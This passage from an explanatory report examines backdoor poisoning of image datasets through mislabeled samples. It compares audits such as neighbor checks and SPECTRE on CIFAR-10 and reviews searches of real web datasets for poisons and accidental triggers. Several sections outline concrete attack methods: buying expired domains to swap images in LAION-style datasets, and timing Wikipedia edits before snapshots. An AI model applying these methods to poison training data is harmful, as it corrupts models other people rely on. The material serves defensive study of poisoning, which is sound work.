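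Correctly labeled images that an audit mistakes for errors provide more cover here than natural errors do, so an attacker doesn't need a dataset full of mistakes. The neighbor check flagged every image whose label differed from most of its neighbors' labels. This led to 2,981 deletions in the truck attack, including 91% of the planted labels, and 2,728 in the dog attack, including 68%. The other deletions, about 1,600 and 1,700, were images the attacker hadn't changed. CIFAR-10 probably has about 270 natural errors by the survey's confirmed rate, so most of those images must have been labeled correctly but looked like members of another class.

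The alternative Jha and colleagues recommend, SPECTRE, looks for unusual samples within each class in the poisoned network's features. Dey and Islam reproduced its success against the truck attack, where it reduced the attack's success rate to 1.0%, but it had to delete 10,000 images. The prototype audit reduced the rate to 0.2% by deleting 2,981. Against the dog attack, SPECTRE deleted 10,000 images and still left a success rate of 51%. If the defender already knows that "cat" is the class under attack, SPECTRE can search that class alone and is roughly as efficient as the prototype audit.

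Using DINOv2 is also faster. Computing its features for the whole dataset took less than five minutes, about 8% of the time needed to train one model, whereas SPECTRE needs a fully trained poisoned model before it can start.

### How many images could pass with the wrong label

The prototype audit removed the truck attack but left about a quarter of the dog attack. To find out where an attacker could hide mislabeled images, Dey and Islam counted the images that could carry a particular wrong label and still pass the neighbor check. For dog→cat, they computed the score that each dog image in the training set would get if it were labeled "cat". An image passes if its score is at most 0.5, so at least 10 of its 20 nearest neighbors must already be labeled "cat". The count uses DINOv2 features and CIFAR-10's original labels, and involves no attack.

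Of the 5,000 dogs in CIFAR-10, 265 could pass as cats. The count is zero for 29 of the 90 combinations of true class and wrong label, including trucks labeled "deer". After dogs labeled "cat", the highest counts are 83 for trucks labeled "automobile", 82 for cats labeled "dog", 72 for automobiles labeled "truck" and 43 for birds labeled "airplane". Ships labeled "bird" are not among the top ten, so at most 36 of the 5,000 ships could pass as birds.

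This is the most direct measurement of cover so far, because it counts the individual images that could hide a wrong label. It shows that cover depends on how similar two classes look, much as human annotators' mistakes do, so a dataset-wide error rate reveals little about it. In CIFAR-10, which has a confirmed error rate of 0.54%, an attacker who wants dogs classified as cats has hundreds of suitable images, while one who wants trucks classified as deer has none.

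Dey and Islam then compared the count with the results of four attacks:

| Attack | Images that could pass | AUPRC of prototype audit | Attack success, no audit | Attack success, after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck→deer | 0 | 0.976 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Automobile→truck | 72 | 0.789 | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Cat→dog | 82 | 0.786 | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| Dog→cat | 265 | 0.727 | 94.7% | 24.3% |

The audit ranks planted labels less well as the count rises, but the strength of the remaining backdoor doesn't track the count. It is almost the same for 72 images as for 265, so the only clear difference is between zero and more than zero. That difference rests on a single attack, because the researchers trained models for only one of the 29 combinations with a count of zero. Ordinary confusion between classes also accounts for part of the remaining backdoor's measured strength. A model trained on clean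 labels classifies 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats, but only 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer.

FLIP didn't use this count to choose its labels, and its 1,500 changes far exceed the 265 images available. Most of the planted labels in the dog attack must therefore have looked suspicious to a neighbor check based on clean labels. The count is more useful as a sign of how much two classes overlap than as an estimate of how many labels an attacker can get past an audit. That number is somewhat higher, because mislabeled images that resemble one another become neighbors and make each other look normal. An attacker who knows which audit the defender will use can also choose labels that weaken it.

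These results all come from CIFAR-10, one network design and one working trigger, a faint wave pattern. With a patch in one corner, the attack succeeded only 32% of the time, so an audit had little room to reduce its success. Jha and colleagues had used patches in all four corners and reached 99.9%. DINOv2 also has an advantage on this dataset because it learned from web images of the same kinds of things, though it never saw CIFAR-10's labels. A nearest-neighbor search using its features classifies 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Dey and Islam warn that on medical scans or satellite images, similar samples may not end up near each other, in which case neither audit would have much evidence of which labels are wrong.

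The experiments also omit the natural errors of a noisier dataset, which would change the count. The annotators of CIFAR-10N confused trucks with automobiles roughly 25% to 30% of the time. If errors occur independently at that rate, and a truck's 20 nearest neighbors are all trucks, the chance that at least 10 of them are labeled "automobile" is between 1.4% and 4.8%. Roughly 70 to 240 of the 5,000 trucks could then pass as automobiles solely because of their neighbors' wrong labels, in addition to those that already look like automobiles. For ships labeled "bird", a mistake people rarely make, the same calculation gives practically none.

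## Label errors and poisons found in datasets in use

Every experiment described so far included a label audit. Outside these experiments, errors in some of the most heavily used datasets went uncorrected for years, and people kept using the faulty labels even after researchers had published corrections.

### How long published errors last

In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues reported label errors in datasets that were nine to twelve years old: the ImageNet validation set from a 2012 competition, the IMDB movie reviews from 2011 and the two CIFAR datasets from 2009. Earlier studies had already found wrong labels in ImageNet, but researchers often assumed that test labels were correct as long as the test data resembled the training data.

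The 2021 survey came with corrected test sets, which use a different label wherever reviewers agreed on one. The survey's comparisons leave out images on which reviewers did not agree. The original test sets remained in use after these corrections. Pang and colleagues still found wrong labels in CIFAR's published test sets in 2025, and Volkov and colleagues relabeled ImageNet's validation set again in 2026.

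Researchers had little reason to switch to corrected labels. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels did not change how models ranked on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, and results on the new labels would have been hard to compare with those in older papers. Several groups have also corrected ImageNet in conflicting ways, so no version was the obvious replacement.

The rankings held only because the errors were fairly rare. When the researchers raised the share of originally mislabeled images in the ImageNet test by 6%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. On CIFAR-10, an increase of 5% was enough to reverse the ranking of a similar pair. A company with noisier data therefore has a better reason to correct its test labels than most ImageNet users do. But correcting test labels wouldn't remove poisons from the training set, where attackers plant them.

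### What developers check

Two common beliefs make label checks seem unnecessary. One is that neural networks tolerate wrong labels, which Northcutt and colleagues say has led some researchers to dismiss label noise as a minor problem. The other is that a larger dataset is more useful than a cleaner one. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) observe in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that nobody can check billions of samples by hand, and that developers have accepted lower quality to get more data. Some research suggests that noisy data helps models handle unfamiliar inputs.

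Security concerns don't seem to have made label checking much more common. In *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) cite a survey by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues in which industry practitioners named backdoor-like attacks among their greatest concerns. Wenger and colleagues call looking for wrong labels the most obvious defense, but dismiss it because modern datasets are too large for people to inspect. According to them, people who worry about backdoors mostly rely on automated defenses, many of which never compare a label with its image.

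If nobody looks at the data, an attacker doesn't need natural errors as cover. Carlini and colleagues similarly say that poisons have to look innocent to human annotators in curated datasets but not in uncurated ones. Natural errors can protect a planted label only when somebody checks the labels but expects to find mistakes.

Confirming that an image file hasn't changed takes much less work than reading labels. Many web datasets consist of links and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. The publisher can include a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from each file, which users can recompute after downloading. Two older face datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, include hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that almost none of the third-party tools for downloading them check the hashes. After the researchers warned the maintainers of ten datasets, six adopted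 the recommended integrity checks. Three datasets released after the warning became public had no hashes.

These are checks on files, so they are weak evidence of how often developers audit labels. But they show that users can skip a check that takes almost no effort, which makes it doubtful that many of them pay people to review labels. A hash also can't detect a label that was already wrong when the publisher collected it.

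### What it would take to poison web data

The missing hashes make possible an attack that Carlini and colleagues call split-view poisoning. An attacker can buy an expired domain that a dataset links to and serve a different image at the old address. The caption is stored in the dataset, so the new image is paired with the old image's caption. Like a label-only attack, this produces a sample whose label doesn't match its content, but the attacker changes the image instead of the label.

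In 2023, an attacker could have bought enough domains for $60 to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million captioned images. Researchers bought a few domains for each of ten datasets and recorded who requested the images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, but they served no images themselves.

To measure the effect, they trained a model on their own copy of LAION-400M, in which they had chosen captions that mentioned a particular class and replaced the paired images with copies of one target image. With 1,000 replacements, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the model assigned the target image to the chosen class in 60% of trials. This attack depends on mismatched captions, but it isn't a backdoor because it affects a single image and has no trigger.

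A second attack targets Wikipedia, which many text datasets copy from official snapshots. The snapshots start on the 1st and 20th of each month and capture articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit a page minutes before its turn. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but the snapshot keeps the planted text, which can then end up in training data.

### What searches of real data found

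Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the domain attack by searching for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. In CC3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images for which they had the original files, they checked every domain that hosted more than ten images. Only one met both conditions. Its new owner was a domain squatter, someone who holds domain names hoping to resell them, and the site returned an advertisement for every image request.

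The squatter had done almost exactly what an attacker would do, and anyone who downloaded the dataset afterward would have received advertisements paired with captions written for other images. The researchers judged the case harmless based on what the site served and who had bought it, but a label audit would have shown only that the captions were wrong.

LAION-400M was harder to search because so much of it had changed. By August 2022, nine months after the baseline version, 183 million images, or about 45% of the dataset, differed from the originals. The test was sensitive, so many of these changes may have been slight. About 4.2 million domains hosted at least one changed image. The researchers examined a few thousand of these domains (about 0.1%), including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing that looked malicious. An attacker who needs only 1,000 images could avoid standing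 out by using domains with few changes.

Ordinary link decay thus produces the same kind of mismatch between image and caption as the attack, and far more often. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found such mismatches while searching CC3M for unusual images in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*. They could download only 2.3 million of the dataset's pairs because many links had expired. Some working links led to a placeholder that read "this image is no longer available", still paired with the missing picture's caption.

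Their search used a model trained on the suspect data itself. The model represents each image as a point, and the method compares points in small random batches. If $d_k(q)$ is the distance from image $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbor in the batch, and $N_k(q)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest neighbors, a simple version of the suspicion score is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

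An image scores 2 if it is twice as far from its neighbors as they are from their own neighbors, and a typical image scores about 1. The version used to search CC3M also adjusts for how the data spreads out around each neighbor.

Similar mislabeled images can make one another look normal in Dey and Islam's neighbor check, and the small batches address this weakness. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch of 1,024 images rarely contains two poisons, so the method usually compares each poison only with unrelated images. In tests with poisons planted at that rate, the method ranked a poison as more suspicious than a clean image over 99% of the time with one type of network. Deleting the highest-ranked 10% of the data cut the success rate of most attacks to below 1% and hardly affected accuracy on ordinary images. When the poisons had correct captions and the method used a second type of network,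 it ranked the poison higher only about 71% of the time.

Huang and colleagues manually inspected the highest-ranked images in the original CC3M data. They describe two kinds of anomaly, placeholder images and repeated pictures of a birthday cake, and attribute neither to an attacker.

### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

Neither search found a confirmed case of planted labels hidden among natural errors. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Their evidence covers only one method of attack and a few public datasets, and a company that found poisons in its private data might never disclose them.

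Routine cleaning does not record whether a label error was deliberate. In their 2021 survey, Northcutt and colleagues asked workers what each sample showed, not how its label came to be wrong. If someone had planted one of the 2,916 ImageNet errors, the survey would list it with the rest.

How much an absence of reports should reassure anyone depends on how likely an attack is to be recognized and reported. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody has poisoned a particular dataset, and that one attack in 20 leads to a public report. If there is no report, the chance of an attack is still

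$$\frac{0.10\times 0.95}{0.10\times 0.95+0.90}\approx 0.095$$

so it has fallen only from 10% to about 9.5%. If four attacks in five led to a report, it would fall to about 2%. These numbers are invented, but the first case seems closer to a world in which people correct wrong labels without asking who made them. The lack of reports is equally poor evidence that hidden attacks are common, since a world with no attacks would produce no reports either.

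### Triggers that nobody is known to have planted

A suspicious pattern can be hard to interpret, as with the birthday cake that Huang and colleagues found in CC3M. The dataset contains 798 similar pictures of a cake with number-shaped candles, all with the same caption. They make up about 0.03% of the pairs the researchers had, three times the share an attacker needs for a working backdoor in this kind of model. The placeholders also repeat, but they appear under many different captions, so the model doesn't learn to connect the picture with any one caption.

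Huang and colleagues suspected that the cake had become an accidental trigger. They used optimization to search for a pattern that would make a model respond to any image as if it showed the cake. A pattern recovered from their own model worked on 92.4% of ImageNet test images. Another, recovered from a public OpenCLIP model trained on a larger web dataset, worked on 98.9%. The researchers conclude that the data contains an unintentional backdoor, which has spread to a model that other people use.

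The success rates alone don't prove that the repeated pictures made the triggers work. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports similar searches that also found working triggers in image and text models trained on clean data. It argues that such weaknesses may be inherent in normal models, like bugs in software. The cake explanation would have stronger support if a comparison showed that captions appearing only once yield much weaker triggers.

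The conclusion that the cake is an accident is also only an inference. The captions apparently describe the pictures correctly, and a stock-image site might publish a set of nearly identical illustrations. An attacker would gain little from making models identify images as birthday cakes. These are good reasons to think nobody planted the pictures, but they come from knowledge of the web and of attackers' motives, and the 798 pictures would look the same if someone had planted them.

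Accidental triggers can arise without repeated pictures. In *Statistical Adversaries*, Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026) searched ImageNet for patterns strongly linked to particular labels and used statistical controls to discard links that could be due to chance. The remaining patterns changed models' predictions in predictable ways and worked across different network designs, which suggests that they come from the dataset rather than a quirk of one network. This effect is weaker than that of a conventional backdoor. The researchers recommend that audits treat such patterns as possible attack routes, even in unpoisoned data.

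However, deleting every such pattern would be a mistake. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* notes that a few pictures of a rare dog breed can quickly improve a model's accuracy on that breed, so the breed is a strong feature with few examples. A defense that measures only how strongly a small group of images affects the model can't easily distinguish such a feature from a trigger.

Wenger and colleagues use the term "natural backdoor" differently, for a backdoor whose trigger is an everyday object already present in the photographs. They searched ImageNet and Open Images, another large photograph collection, for objects that often appear alongside many other kinds of object. Jeans, for example, appear in pictures of guitars, motorcycles and umbrellas. Their method builds a network that links objects appearing together in enough images, picks a well-connected object as the trigger, and then selects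 classes that often appear with it but seldom with one another. The researchers had to create the backdoor itself by changing the labels of images that contained the trigger.

In their main test on Open Images, the researchers changed the labels on a fifth of the training data. Models trained on this data put 68% of images containing the trigger in the attacker's class, compared with 0% for models trained without changed labels. The 0% result shows that objects can appear together often without becoming a trigger for an arbitrary class. It doesn't rule out accidental triggers in Open Images, because the researchers picked the attacker's class themselves and had no reason to expect an unpoisoned model to favor it.

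Such an attack would also be hard to clean up. The spectral signatures detector flagged 65% of the relabeled images, but deleting everything it flagged and retraining lowered the attack's success by only 4%. An auditor looking at the images could see that a guitar was mislabeled, and might notice that the mislabeled guitars all appeared with jeans.

Wrong labels that share a feature can still have an innocent cause, as with ImageNet's tigers labeled "tiger cat". Northcutt and colleagues found that most errors in the ten datasets they studied were systematic rather than random. To tell whether images of guitars with jeans were mislabeled deliberately, an auditor would have to find out who supplied the labels and whether the same people had made the same mistake elsewhere.
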